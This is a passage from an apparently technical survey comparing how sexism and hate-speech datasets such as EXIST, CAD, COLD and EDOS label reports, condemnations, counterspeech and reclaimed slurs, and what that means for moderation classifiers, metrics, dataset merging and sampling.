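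A direct message is itself sexist or encourages sexism. A reported message describes a sexist situation that one or more women suffered, and a judgemental message condemns sexist situations or behaviour. In the example of a judgemental message, the writer remarks that "as usual" it was the woman who gave up her job for her family.

The other two examples match English translations in the paper by Chiril and colleagues almost word for word. Chiril and colleagues use the tweet from the woman on the metro to show what a moderator should leave alone, but EXIST's binary task labels it "sexist". The other tweet claims that a woman needs only love and a full fridge in return for her housework. Chiril and colleagues call this descriptive, because it is about women and not addressed to one, while EXIST calls it direct. Chiril and colleagues' French dataset uses "direct" much more narrowly than EXIST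 does, which matters to anyone combining the two.

The table applies the labels to some versions of the running example. The last column repeats the approach of the earlier decision table.

| Post | Chiril and colleagues | EXIST, tweets | EXIST, memes and videos | Expresses prejudice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You're a woman, you're too emotional to run a company. | Direct | Direct | Direct | Yes |
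| Women are too emotional to run a company. | Descriptive | Direct | Direct | Yes |
| My uncle says women are too emotional to run a company, and he's right. | Unclear | Direct | Direct | Yes |
| My boss told me women are too emotional to run a company. | Reporting | Reported | No label fits | No |
| It is sexist to say women are too emotional to run a company. | Reporting | Judgemental | Judgemental | No |
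| Label for all five in the yes-or-no task | Sexist content | Sexist | Sexist | – |

For tweets, EXIST's three intentions suit moderation better than the French labels. They separate reports from condemnations and group sexist posts by what the author is doing rather than whom the author is addressing. The problem is limited to the binary label, so an operator who wants to remove only sexist tweets can treat "direct" as the positive class and everything else as harmless.

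### How well the 2025 systems did

The 2025 competition took its tweets from the 2023 edition, which had 10,034 in English and Spanish. Teams could also enter systems for memes and TikTok videos. These results are for systems that gave a single answer for each post. The normalised score comes from EXIST's official metric. A perfect system scores 1, and a system that assigns no labels scores 0.

| Task in 2025 | Systems | F1 of the best-ranked system | Its normalised score | Average normalised score |
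|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: sexist or not | 158 | 0.817 | 0.841 | 0.678 |
| Tweets: intention | 138 | 0.569 | 0.662 | 0.388 |
| Memes: sexist or not | 18 | 0.781 | 0.688 | 0.471 |
| Memes: intention | 15 | 0.563 | 0.578 | 0.308 |

The same system, a small language model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, came first in both tweet tasks. Its two F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because the binary score covers only the sexist class and the intention score is a macro F1 over all four classes. But the normalised scores were also much lower for intention, and the average score fell much further than the best score. About a quarter of the systems for tweet intention (33 of 138) did no better than answering "not sexist" every time, compared with five of 158 in the binary task.

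These systems did well on the task that counts reports of sexism, such as the one about the woman on the metro, as sexist content. They did much worse at separating such reports from direct messages, such as the one saying women only need a full fridge. The systems date from 2025 and many were small, so newer models may have closed some of the gap. The winner's macro F1 of 0.569 also doesn't show how often it mistook a report for a direct message. Confusing reported messages with judgemental ones wouldn't affect removal, but confusing either kind with direct messages would matter a great deal, and either mistake could account for most of the points it lost.

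### Which mistakes cost most

EXIST's official metric makes this harder to see. Plaza and colleagues argue that a suitable metric has to treat a confusion between "not sexist" and any sexist class as more serious than a confusion between two sexist classes. They use the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), which compares the system's label s with the correct label g:

ICM = 2 × IC(s) + 2 × IC(g) − 3 × IC(s and g together)

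IC, or information content, is −log₂ of the share of posts that have the label, so a rarer label has a higher IC. If s and g are both subclasses of "sexist", the metric subtracts the IC of "sexist" when it combines them, because they have that class in common. If one of them is "not sexist", they have nothing in common and the metric subtracts nothing.

The numbers of memes in the 2026 training set are enough for a worked example. Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, count 1,801 memes that are not sexist, 902 direct ones and 446 judgemental ones, or 3,149 altogether. The information contents are then:

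- not sexist: −log₂(1,801 / 3,149) = 0.806
- sexist, direct and judgemental together: −log₂(1,348 / 3,149) = 1.224
- direct: −log₂(902 / 3,149) = 1.804
- judgemental: −log₂(446 / 3,149) = 2.820

The correct label for a meme that condemns sexism is "judgemental". If a system labels it "direct", the two labels have a combined information content of 1.804 + 2.820 − 1.224 = 3.400, and the score is 2 × 1.804 + 2 × 2.820 − 3 × 3.400 = −0.952. If the system labels it "not sexist", the combined information content is 0.806 + 2.820 = 3.626, and the score is −3.626.

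| Label given to a condemning meme | ICM | If the platform removes "direct" memes |
|---|---|---|
| Judgemental (correct) | 2.820 | The meme stays up |
| Direct | −0.952 | The platform wrongly removes the meme |
| Not sexist | −3.626 | The meme stays up |

ICM gives by far the worst score to labelling a condemnation harmless, which does no damage on such a platform, and a much milder one to labelling it direct sexism, which gets the critic's post deleted. A team that tunes its system for a high ICM will therefore do better to label a doubtful condemnation direct than harmless. F1 doesn't solve this, because it penalises both mistakes equally.

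Munisamy and colleagues cite a meme that describes a family table where the father gets the biggest piece of fried fish and the mother the smallest. Four of the six annotators called it judgemental, one called it direct and one said it wasn't sexist. Their system labelled it "not sexist", which the competition counts as a serious error, though a moderator would have been happy with that label.

The metric makes sense, for example, for sociologists who want to find every post about sexism, including testimony, because for them missing a post is worse than assigning it the wrong intention. But on the website for the 2025 edition, the EXIST organisers also called for moderation tools that could "raise alarms or automatically remove such content". A competition with that aim should at least publish how many reported and judgemental posts each system labels as direct.

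### Memes, videos and the missing label

When EXIST added memes in 2024, it kept the labels "direct" and "judgemental" for them but dropped "reported". The only explanation on EXIST's website for 2026 is that this is "due to the characteristics of the memes". The organisers presumably meant that people seldom use memes to describe what happened to them. A meme is usually a stock picture with a joke on it, and a joke about sexism tends to either express the prejudice or mock it.

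That reasoning doesn't apply to videos. People often talk about their own lives in them, and a woman could easily make a TikTok about a sexist remark her boss made. EXIST nevertheless used the same two labels for videos as for memes. Its example of a judgemental video has the caption "remember it clearly" and hashtags about the male gaze and objectification, so it seems to recount somebody's own experience. An annotator can treat such a video as a condemnation if the speaker is obviously angry. If she tells the story flatly, neither label fits. The binary definition includes descriptions of sexist situations, so the annotator has to call her video sexist and then label it as either condemning the remark, which she hasn't done, or being sexist itself.

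Removing a label also makes the remaining ones easier to misread. Munisamy and colleagues describe the judgemental class as "implicit or ironic sexist intent", which is nearly the opposite of the official definition. This didn't affect their system's training, because the system learned from the annotators' votes, not the description. But an engineer who relied on the description might decide to remove judgemental memes as a subtle form of sexism. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, describe the judgemental class correctly, but they leave criticism out of their definition of the broad sexist class, under which a meme belongs if it depicts a sexist situation or "endorses sexist behavior".

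Definitions matter more when they are used as instructions for a language model. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026), a study of sexist and misogynistic memes, copied EXIST's binary definition into its prompts. Under that definition, a meme is sexist if it "criticizes a sexist behavior" and non-sexist if it does not "prejudice, underestimate, or discriminate women". A meme that mocks a sexist boss meets both criteria. A model that follows the first one carefully will flag the meme, even if it recognizes that the boss is the target.

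### The 2026 competition

The 2026 edition left out tweets and used just over 8,200 memes and TikTok videos in English and Spanish. Its main novelty was recording people's physical responses as they viewed the material. They wore an EEG headset, which records electrical activity in the brain, along with eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate watch. The organisers hoped to capture reactions that people don't put into words. They received 1,306 sets of answers from 122 teams.

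The brain recordings (EEG) did little to separate condemnation from sexism. Fasulo and colleagues compared 10,171 recordings across the intention classes and found a statistically significant difference, but it accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and none of the 80 EEG measurements was significant by itself. They tested only for simple, linear patterns and left the EEG out of their system. The recordings may have differed so little because a meme that condemns sexism is often about as unpleasant to look at as a sexist one.

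Intention was still difficult to classify. Fasulo and colleagues' system ranked 12th on memes among systems giving a single answer, with a normalised score of 0.501, and fourth when the task was to predict how the annotators' votes would split. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) scored at best 0.393 on memes and 0.490 on videos. They note that to tell direct from judgemental content, a system must work out whether the author endorses, quotes, reports or criticises it.

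Munisamy and colleagues scored 0.378 and came 49th of 187. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.238. Their system used only the text of each meme and ignored the picture, which is a serious handicap when the irony is in the picture. In their own validation test, its F1 was 0.579 for memes that were not sexist, 0.418 for direct ones and 0.071 for judgemental ones. It labelled no memes judgemental during the first two rounds of training. The training data had only half as many judgemental memes as direct ones, and the system seems to have first learned a rough boundary between sexist and non-sexist memes.

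### Using these datasets for moderation

An operator can still use both datasets if the finer labels are available. The positive class should be the 825 direct and descriptive tweets in the French corpus and the direct posts in EXIST. Reports and condemnations then go in the harmless class for training but keep their own labels for testing. The binary "sexist" label is not enough for this because it doesn't record the author's stance. Tweets from EXIST's 2021 and 2022 editions would therefore need relabelling, since the intention task began only in 2023.

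The correction is smaller for memes than for the French tweets, but still large. Of the 1,348 sexist memes with an agreed intention in the 2026 training set, 902 are direct and the other 446 condemn sexism. If a platform used a perfect detector of EXIST's "sexist" class to decide what to remove, the detector's precision would be 67%.

Moving the reports out of the positive class also leaves some datasets with little sexist content. In the French corpus, the positive class shrinks from 34% of the tweets to 7%, and only 45 of those tweets address a woman directly. The builders would have to collect many more examples separately to train a classifier for removing posts. Someone also has to rewatch the videos labelled direct or judgemental to find those in which women are only describing what happened to them.

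## Schemes that give criticism, counterspeech and discussion their own labels

Other schemes exclude reports and condemnations of prejudice from the positive class and give some of them separate labels. An engineer who ignores those labels still gets a positive class that mostly means "the author expresses prejudice", which is a much safer default than the French corpus or EXIST provides. But some of the separate labels are so rare that a classifier can barely learn them, and the boundary of the positive class differs between schemes.

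### Talking about prejudice and opposing it

Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, labelled 20,000 tweets from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Their label "hostility" covers abuse or intense negativity towards an East Asian person, group, country or institution. "Counter speech" explicitly challenges or condemns such abuse, or expresses solidarity with its targets. "Discussion of East Asian prejudice" covers tweets that talk about the prejudice without expressing or opposing it, and "neutral" covers everything else.

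The remaining label, "criticism", covers tweets that criticise an East Asian country, government or other target without becoming abusive. It does not cover criticism of prejudice. A tweet saying that the Chinese Communist Party hid information about the virus counts as criticism, but one saying that hiding information is "just like" the party counts as hostility.

Under these definitions, a woman's account of being shouted at on a bus would presumably count as discussion, unless she also condemned the man. But the examples of discussion also include "It's not racist to call it the Wuhan virus". The label therefore covers both victims and people who think the victims exaggerate. A platform would leave both kinds of post up, so this does no harm to removal decisions, but nobody could use the label to measure how often a classifier wrongly flags victims' posts.

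Two trained annotators labelled each tweet. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.53 for hostility, 0.46 for discussion, 0.33 for counterspeech and 0.27 for criticism. Combining discussion with counterspeech raised agreement to 0.5. Annotators apparently found it easier to see that a tweet was about prejudice than to decide whether the tweet opposed it, and a platform needs only the first judgement to decide what to remove. The weak agreement on criticism is more worrying, because mislabelling criticism can lead a platform to remove a legitimate political opinion.

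The researchers also combined discussion and counterspeech before training classifiers, since only 116 tweets (0.6%) were counterspeech. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.83 over the four remaining classes. That figure is high largely because two-thirds of the tweets were neutral, and the model recognised 92% of those. It misclassified 340 of 2,000 validation tweets. If about 115 of those were neutral, the other 225 were among some 650 tweets with the remaining labels, so the model classified only about 65% of that group correctly. It mainly confused hostility with criticism. It seldom confused hostility with discussion of prejudice, which is encouraging for moderators who want to remove hostile posts but keep posts that discuss prejudice.

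Each tweet could have only one label, and hostility took priority over the others. One example says it isn't fair to blame Chinese scientists and that people should blame "their lying government". The tweet defends the scientists but attacks the government, so it is labelled only as hostility.

### Counterspeech that needs something to answer

*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments that can each have several labels. Three labels are for abuse: against an identity such as race or gender, against an affiliation such as a political party, and against a person. The other three are counter speech, non-hateful slurs and neutral.

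In CAD, counterspeech must challenge abuse posted earlier in the thread. If a woman begins a thread with "It is sexist to say women are too emotional to run a company", her post is labelled neutral because it doesn't respond to an earlier abusive post. A post in which she reports a sexist remark by her boss is also neutral. The scheme doesn't label either post as abuse, but it also doesn't distinguish them from the other neutral entries, which make up 80% of the labels.

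Counterspeech accounts for 220 labels, or 0.8%, and its kappa was only 0.27. The researchers attribute this low agreement to its rarity, which gave annotators little practice, and to the difficulty of judging whether a reply opposes abuse or quietly supports it. Non-hateful slurs were even rarer, but their kappa was 0.75, perhaps because slurs are easy to find.

The best classifier, BERT, had an F1 of 0.90 for neutral entries, 0.46 for identity-directed abuse and 0.09 for counterspeech. This is a poor test of whether a machine can recognise counterspeech, because the annotators had read the whole thread while the model's input was a single comment. One of the researchers' examples, "Sorry but that's just factually incorrect", can't be recognised as opposing racism without the comment it answers. The F1 also doesn't show how many critics would have had their comments removed as abuse. Vidgen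 and colleagues found no pattern in the counterspeech that the model misclassified.

*Thou shalt not hate* (2018), an older dataset, defines counterspeech in almost the opposite way. It covers comments made directly on hateful YouTube videos and excludes replies to other comments. It has 6,898 comments labelled as counterspeech and 7,026 labelled as not counterspeech. The second group can contain both hateful and harmless comments, so an engineer looking for examples of either would have to label it again.

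Researchers can find counterspeech more easily by sampling conversations already known to contain it. *Dialogues of Dissent* (Levi, Ron and colleagues, 2025) uses 92 Twitter conversations chosen to include both hate against Jews and replies opposing it. Of the 720 tweets, 123 (17%) were labelled hate, 175 (24%) counter-hate and 422 neither. One expert annotated every tweet, so agreement between annotators could not be measured. People can also write counterspeech specifically for a dataset, as they did for *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which includes it among the non-hateful examples because models may misclassify it as hate when it quotes hate.

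### Replies that are abusive themselves

People who answer hate are often rude. In one of the conversations that Levi and colleagues studied, someone responds to a hateful tweet by calling its author an antisemitic neo-Nazi and telling them to crawl back under a rock. Their scheme labels this reply only as counter-hate. In CAD, an annotator could mark such a reply as both counterspeech and abuse of a person.

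*Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) is stricter. It treats every hateful reply as abusive, whatever the reply is answering, and keeps a "supportive" label for replies that oppose hate without being hateful themselves. It criticises CAD for classing counterspeech as non-abusive even when it contains hate. The criticism is only partly fair, since CAD's annotators could add a second label. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, define counterspeech even more narrowly, as non-aggressive, so the rude reply would not qualify.

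The label can also depend on whether the annotator sees the comment being answered. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) gives the example of a Reddit comment that looks like hate by itself but becomes counter-hate when read below the hateful comment it answers, because its offensive language is aimed at that comment.

CAD's approach is the best of these for moderation because a reply can both oppose prejudice and insult a person, and CAD labels the two separately. A platform can then leave the reply alone under its hate speech rule and still consider it under its harassment rule. A single counter-hate label also carries a more serious risk, because it can cover replies that are themselves prejudiced. Levi and colleagues include replies that denounce the social group of the person who posted the hate. If someone answers an antisemitic tweet by insulting everyone from its author's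 country, a classifier trained to treat all counter-hate as harmless would learn to allow that reply.

### Slurs used without hostility

Reclaimed slurs are hard to label for a different reason, because the same sentence can be friendly from one author and hostile from another. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, collected 39,811 Reddit comments containing one of three slurs, for gay men, Black people and transgender people. They took three categories from the philosopher Christopher Hom, who holds that contempt is part of a slur's meaning, and added a fourth for unrelated words with the same spelling.

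| Label | What it covers | Comments | Share | Annotators disagreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Contempt for a person or group, including oneself | 20,531 | 52% | 9% |
| Appropriative | Reclaimed use by the targeted group, in which the slur loses its force | 553 | 1% | 68% |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Counterspeech, quotation, discussion, recollection and sarcasm, in which the slur keeps its force | 16,729 | 42% | 35% |
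| Homonym | Another word, such as a short form of "transmission" | 1,998 | 5% | 32% |

"Recollection" covers posts in which people describe somebody using a slur against them. It is one of the few categories in these schemes designed for victims' testimony. Unfortunately, it is a subcategory, and the corpus labels record only the four main categories.

The overall kappa was 0.60, but the annotators disagreed about two-thirds of the reclaimed slurs. To check part of the problem, Kurrek and colleagues relabelled 100 comments from a parody forum for transgender people, all originally labelled "derogatory". This time they looked at each author's history and the rest of the thread, and they changed 44 of the labels. Some of the "derogatory" comments were by transgender people mocking how others talk about them.

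This is a good reason to give reclaimed slurs their own label, but also to apply it carefully. Annotators should use it only when the post or its context shows that the author belongs to the group the slur targets, and otherwise mark the post as unclear. If they guess from the author's tone or dialect, a classifier may learn to excuse slurs from anyone who writes like a member of the group. CAD avoids this guesswork by using one label for reclaimed, quoted and criticised slurs, which may be why its annotators agreed so well. But with a single label, researchers can't count a classifier's errors on reclaimed slurs separately.

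Those errors are common. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) trained BERT on the same corpus to separate derogatory comments from everything else. It flagged 88% of the derogatory comments, 47% of the reclaimed slurs and 10% of the other non-derogatory comments. Adding each comment's forum as an input cut the rate for reclaimed slurs to 40% without reducing the share of derogatory comments it caught. Jigsaw's Perspective, which had not been trained on this corpus, did much worse. It flagged 71% of derogatory comments, 53% of reclaimed slurs and 53% of other non-derogatory uses.

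### A label for opposing bias

A simpler scheme gives a single label to every post that opposes prejudice, whether or not it responds to anyone. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) collected 37,480 comments about race, gender and region from the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Weibo for *COLD*. Most have only an "offensive" or "non-offensive" label. For the 5,323 test comments, three annotators each chose from four labels: attacks on individuals, attacks on groups, "anti-bias" and other inoffensive content.

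The kappa was 0.82 for the two broad labels and 0.76 for all four, so the extra distinctions reduced agreement only slightly. The anti-bias label covers 668 comments, or 13% of the test set, which is enough to test a classifier properly. The researchers' detector, based on a Chinese version of BERT, correctly classified 85% of attacks on groups, 80% of attacks on individuals and 81% of other inoffensive comments, but only 38% of anti-bias comments, most of which it wrongly flagged as offensive.

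Weighted by the number of comments, the four rates average 77%, but the detector's reported accuracy is 81%, so one of the rates may be a misprint. If the anti-bias rate is the wrong one, the correct value would be about 69%, which is still the lowest of the four.

The way the researchers built the training set may have contributed. They labelled 500 comments by hand, trained a classifier on them, used it to label new comments, and sorted these into groups by score. They then checked about a tenth of each group and accepted the whole group if 90% of the checked labels were right. This check could easily miss mistakes about anti-bias comments, because a group can be 90% correct even if most of its few anti-bias comments are mislabelled.

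Deng and colleagues also mention Zhou and colleagues' dataset of 28,000 examples on social bias in Chinese dialogues, which covers implicit attitudes towards the groups people discuss. This focus on attitudes is closer to labelling stance than COLD's training labels are.

### Sexism datasets with no label for reports

Some sexism datasets exclude reports of sexism by definition but give them no label. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) presents EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a dataset of 20,000 Reddit and Gab comments that defines sexist content as abuse directed at women because of their gender. A woman who reports her boss's sexist remark isn't abusing women, so her post should fall outside this definition. However, the definition doesn't explicitly exclude such reports, and Kirk and colleagues avoided categories based on the author's motives because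 "speaker intent is difficult to gauge".

One of the four categories of sexist content in EDOS is "prejudiced discussion", which makes up about 10% of the sexist posts. It covers posts that deny or justify discrimination, such as one that blames rape on women's clothes. Despite the name, it isn't meant for posts that discuss prejudice critically.

In *BeyondGender*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that critical discussions of inequality were labelled "sexist" in EDOS and in the Chinese dataset SWSR. They relabelled 4,800 comments from EDOS and 3,100 from SWSR under a narrower rule, in which a text is sexist only if it shows the poster's own prejudice or discrimination. They also added 13,200 YouTube comments. Because the rule labels the poster's stance, it should not count reports or condemnations of sexism as sexist. But they don't say how many labels they changed, so it's hard to know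 whether EDOS mislabels many such discussions or only a few.

*BeyondGender* has a label for misandry, or hatred of men, that lists "women's anger against their oppressors" and words such as "mansplaining" among the signs. Annotators apply the label only after deciding that a text is sexist, but an annotator who has the list in mind could easily decide that an angry complaint about a sexist boss counts as sexist.

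The best models had an F1 of 0.86 for sexism in English, the same as a program that flagged every comment would get. A model that labelled every comment non-sexist had an accuracy of 24%, so about 76% of the test comments were sexist, and flagging every comment would give a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1. The score is therefore not evidence that any of the models could distinguish sexism from discussion of it. Every model misclassified one Chinese example, a historical account containing sexist words.

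### The schemes compared

The percentages in the table are shares of all labels or posts in the dataset, or in the test set for COLD.

| Dataset | Positive class | Labels for spared posts, apart from neutral | Agreement | Classifier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian prejudice, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020 | Hostility, 19.5% | Criticism 7.2%, discussion 5.1%, counterspeech 0.6% | Kappa 0.53 for hostility; 0.27, 0.46 and 0.33 for the others | F1 0.83 over four classes |
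| CAD, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021 | Abuse of identities, affiliations or persons, 18.9% | Counterspeech 0.8%, non-hateful slurs 0.5% | Kappa 0.58 overall; 0.27 and 0.75 for the spared labels | F1 0.46 for identity-directed abuse, 0.09 for counterspeech |
| Slur corpus, Kurrek and colleagues, 2020 | Derogatory, 52% | Other non-derogatory 42%, homonyms 5%, reclaimed 1% | Kappa 0.60 | Flagged 88% of derogatory, 10% of other non-derogatory and 47% of reclaimed uses |
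| COLD, Deng and colleagues, 2022 | Attacks on individuals or groups, 40% | Anti-bias 13% | Kappa 0.76 | Right on 85% of attacks and 38% of anti-bias comments |
| EDOS, Kirk and colleagues, 2023 | Sexist, 24% | None | Experts settled disagreements | Macro F1 0.87 |
| *BeyondGender*, Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Sexist, 48% in English and 20% in Chinese | None | Same label for 93% of a sample | F1 0.86 in English, no better than flagging everything |
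| *Dialogues of Dissent*, Levi and colleagues, 2025 | Hate, 17% | Counter-hate 24% | One annotator | – |

Each label's share of the posts mostly reflects how the researchers collected them. Counterspeech is 30 times as common in *Dialogues of Dissent* as in CAD because the first team picked conversations that contained it, while the CAD team picked forums likely to contain abuse. The classifier results come from different tests and mostly from old models, so they can't be used to rank the schemes.

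Annotator agreement is somewhat more informative. It was poor in both datasets where annotators had to separate counterspeech from several similar labels, and good in COLD, where they only had to recognise opposition to bias. The data and annotators differ too much to be sure why. Still, a dataset builder with limited money would probably do well to start with one broad label for posts that oppose prejudice and another for posts that report it, a pair that none of the seven datasets quite offers.

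### Three posts under four schemes

Here are three invented posts containing the same slur for Chinese people. The first is a victim's report, the second is a reply to somebody who used the slur, and the third is a Chinese woman's message to her friends. Two of the schemes were designed for posts about other groups, but their definitions also apply here.

| Post | East Asian prejudice | CAD | Slur corpus | *Dialogues of Dissent* |
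|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man on the bus called me a [slur] and told me to go home. | Discussion | Non-hateful slur | Non-derogatory (recollection) | Neither |
| Chinese people aren't "[slur]s", you racist idiot. | Counterspeech | Counterspeech, non-hateful slur, abuse of a person | Non-derogatory (counterspeech) | Counter-hate |
| Dumplings at mine tonight, who's coming, my [slur]s? | Neutral | Non-hateful slur | Reclaimed | Neither |

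Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report that researchers still commonly frame the task as hate or not hate. When an engineer reduces these labels to those two, the report and the dinner invitation correctly become "not hateful" under all four schemes, but the labels no longer show that both contain a slur or that one is testimony. An operator who later wants to put a warning on slurs has to label everything again.

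Without separate labels, test results are also less informative. In the slur corpus, BERT wrongly flagged about 2,100 of the 19,280 comments that weren't derogatory, a false positive rate of 11%. The rate for reclaimed slurs was 47%, which couldn't have been measured without a separate label. There are so few reclaimed slurs that a model could flag every one of them and the overall rate would rise by less than two percentage points.

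The reduced labels conflict on the rude reply. Three of the schemes label it not hateful, but in CAD its label depends on which kinds of abuse the engineer counts. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) treated all three kinds in CAD as toxic, which makes the reply toxic. That choice is sensible for detecting rudeness but bad for detecting prejudice, because only 2,712 of CAD's 5,190 abuse labels are for abuse of an identity. If a platform used a perfect detector of the combined class to remove prejudice, its precision would be about 52%.

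CAD's engineers lost information in the same way. They had too few non-hateful slurs to train on, so they moved those entries to the neutral class. The non-hateful slur label remains in the published data, and anyone can still use it to test a model.

### What happens when engineers merge datasets

Because hateful posts are rare and labelling is expensive, engineers often want to combine several datasets. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, trained a classifier on seven existing datasets of sexism and misogyny, though they used it only to help choose comments for annotators to label. But datasets can label the same kind of post differently. EXIST's yes-or-no label counts the woman's report of her boss's remark as sexist, and *BeyondGender*'s does not. If an engineer merges the two because column names like "sexist" and "hateful" make it look simple, nearly identical posts will have opposite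 labels.

The effect on a classifier is easy to work out. Suppose the training data contain a set of reports that the model can't tell apart, with n₁ labelled sexist and n₀ labelled harmless. The model gives them all the same score, p. Standard training picks the p that minimises this penalty:

penalty = −n₁ log p − n₀ log(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest where n₁/p = n₀/(1 − p), which gives:

p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₀)

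When datasets that label reports of sexism differently are combined, whether a classifier flags victims' testimony can depend on how many reports each dataset contributes. The French corpus of Chiril and colleagues has 3,222 such reports, labelled "sexist content". If 1,000 similar reports were added from a dataset that labels them harmless, the score would be 3,222 / 4,222, or 0.76, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag every report. If 5,000 were added instead, the score would fall to 0.39 and the classifier would flag none.

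In practice, classifiers can usually tell the datasets apart, which may be worse than if they couldn't. If one dataset consists of French tweets and the other of English Reddit comments, a model can learn to label reports of sexism as sexist in French and harmless in English. It will then score well on a test set merged in the same way, and the engineer will have no reason to suspect a problem until the classifier is used on French Reddit posts.

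Bertie Vidgen worked on the East Asian prejudice dataset, CAD and EDOS, yet they treat denials of prejudice differently. In the first, a tweet denying that "Wuhan virus" is a racist name is labelled as discussion, which is outside the positive class. CAD's example of subtle abuse is a comment denying that Black people face discrimination, and EDOS counts denying discrimination against women as sexist. Denying that one phrase is racist isn't quite the same as denying discrimination altogether, but a classifier trained on all three datasets would have to learn that distinction on its own.

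Datasets that define sexism differently can sometimes be merged safely. If everything that is sexist under a narrow definition is also sexist under a broad one, then any post correctly labelled non-sexist under the broad definition is also non-sexist under the narrow one. An engineer who wants to use the narrow definition can therefore reuse the broad dataset's non-sexist posts unchanged and have people recheck only the sexist ones. Luo and colleagues did roughly this when they relabelled samples from EDOS and SWSR under their stricter criteria and added non-sexist posts from earlier datasets to the training data.

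EDOS covers only abuse of women, while *BeyondGender* also covers prejudice against men. A comment saying that all men are rapists could therefore be "not sexist" in EDOS and sexist in *BeyondGender*. EDOS's annotators marked 2,098 of its 15,146 non-sexist comments as abuse aimed mainly at some other group, so anyone using the non-sexist comments as harmless examples should check those 2,098 first.

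An engineer merging datasets should start from the most detailed labels available and decide whether each one belongs in the class for expressed prejudice. CAD's identity-directed abuse, for instance, can join EXIST's "direct" posts in that class. If a dataset has only a yes-or-no label based on a broader definition, someone has to reread its positive posts or leave them out.

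## Choosing posts and giving annotators enough context

A classifier can't learn to allow accounts of sexism at work from a dataset that contains none, however good the labels are. How researchers collect posts therefore determines which mistakes the classifier can learn to avoid. Labels also depend on how much context annotators see, because the same post may report prejudice in one thread and express it in another.

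### What each way of collecting brings in

Random samples represent a platform's content, but contain very little about prejudice. For *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers labelled 20,000 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They labelled 151 of 10,000 comments toxic when they could also read the previous comment, and 59 of the other 10,000 when they couldn't. Few comments in such a sample would condemn prejudice, because there is little prejudice to condemn.

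Most dataset builders therefore find posts by searching for particular words or phrases. A search for "too emotional" returns posts from a man who says it about women, a woman whose boss said it to her, and a columnist who objects to it. Having all three kinds of post is useful because a classifier has to tell them apart, but the search terms determine how many of each end up in the data.

For EXIST's tweets, Plaza and colleagues started with more than 400 search expressions, including common ways of belittling women and, for balance, expressions that sexists use less. The search returned over 8 million tweets. The organisers kept 183 Spanish and 163 English expressions and drew about 20 training tweets from each, so a rare expression counts as much as a common one. They also took only one tweet per author, which stops a classifier from learning one prolific person's habits. For the French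 corpus, Chiril and colleagues collected 205,000 tweets, about 70,000 of them with hashtags such as #balancetonporc, which helps to explain why reports make up 80% of the corpus's sexist content.

Collecting posts by search term can also lead a classifier to learn associations that have nothing to do with prejudice. In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues trained a simple word-weight model on tweets that earlier researchers had gathered largely by keyword. Many of the tweets insulted a woman on television called Kat without being sexist, so the model learned to treat "Kat" as a sign that a tweet was not sexist. The three strongest signs of sexism were "sexist", "girl" and "RT", the mark of a retweet. Relying on "sexist" and "RT" could lead a model to mislabel posts by critics and reporters, who often call things sexist and pass on other people's words.

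Samory and colleagues also collected tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but", and annotators judged 773 of 1,280 tweets (60%) to be sexist. A pilot had shown that the phrase made annotators expect sexism in whatever followed, so the researchers deleted it before the real labelling. This wouldn't work for condemnations collected by searching for "it is sexist to say", because those words are what make the post a condemnation. If they stay in, the classifier may learn to recognise only that way of objecting. Searching for the prejudiced claim itself is safer, since it finds posts of every stance.

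### How many posts to label

If a share p of the collected posts are condemnations, annotators need to label about N / p posts to find N of them. The table shows this number for 500 condemnations, using counterspeech as a stand-in because researchers have counted it. The costs assume that five workers label each post for five cents each, as in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*.

| Source of posts | Share that is counterspeech | Posts to label | Payments to workers |
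|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments containing hate words, and replies to them | 23.7% | 2,110 | $530 |
| Reddit forums likely to contain abuse (CAD) | 0.8% | 62,500 | $15,600 |
| A sample with one in 1,000 (assumed) | 0.1% | 500,000 | $125,000 |

To be 95% sure of reaching 500, the builders should label 7% or 8% more posts than this.

The cheapest method started from a list of 1,726 hate words, so it would miss prejudice that uses none of them, such as "women are too emotional to run a company." A dataset collected that way would include many posts objecting to slurs but few objecting to politely worded sexism.

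Looking at replies helps with both problems. Of the comments that contained a hate word, 19% were counterspeech, compared with 23% of all comments in the dataset, so the replies to hateful comments must have contained a higher share of it. Builders can find a few hundred sexist claims by any method, including reading, and then label all the replies. This won't find many victims' accounts, though, since a woman describing her day at work usually isn't replying to anybody. Testimony hashtags are still useful for finding those accounts, as long as builders also collect sexist posts that use the same hashtags.

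### Pairs that differ only in stance

Another way to fill a rare class is to edit existing posts. Samory and colleagues paid crowd workers 20 cents to change a sexist post as little as possible so that it made sense but was no longer sexist. The workers produced 2,247 edited versions of 1,303 posts, and a further check found that only 2.3% of the edits were still sexist.

A simple model's F1 fell from about 0.90 on ordinary tweets to below 0.70 when edited posts replaced all the harmless ones in the test set. Replacing half the harmless training posts with edited ones recovered most of the loss, and the retrained models did at least as well as before on ordinary tweets.

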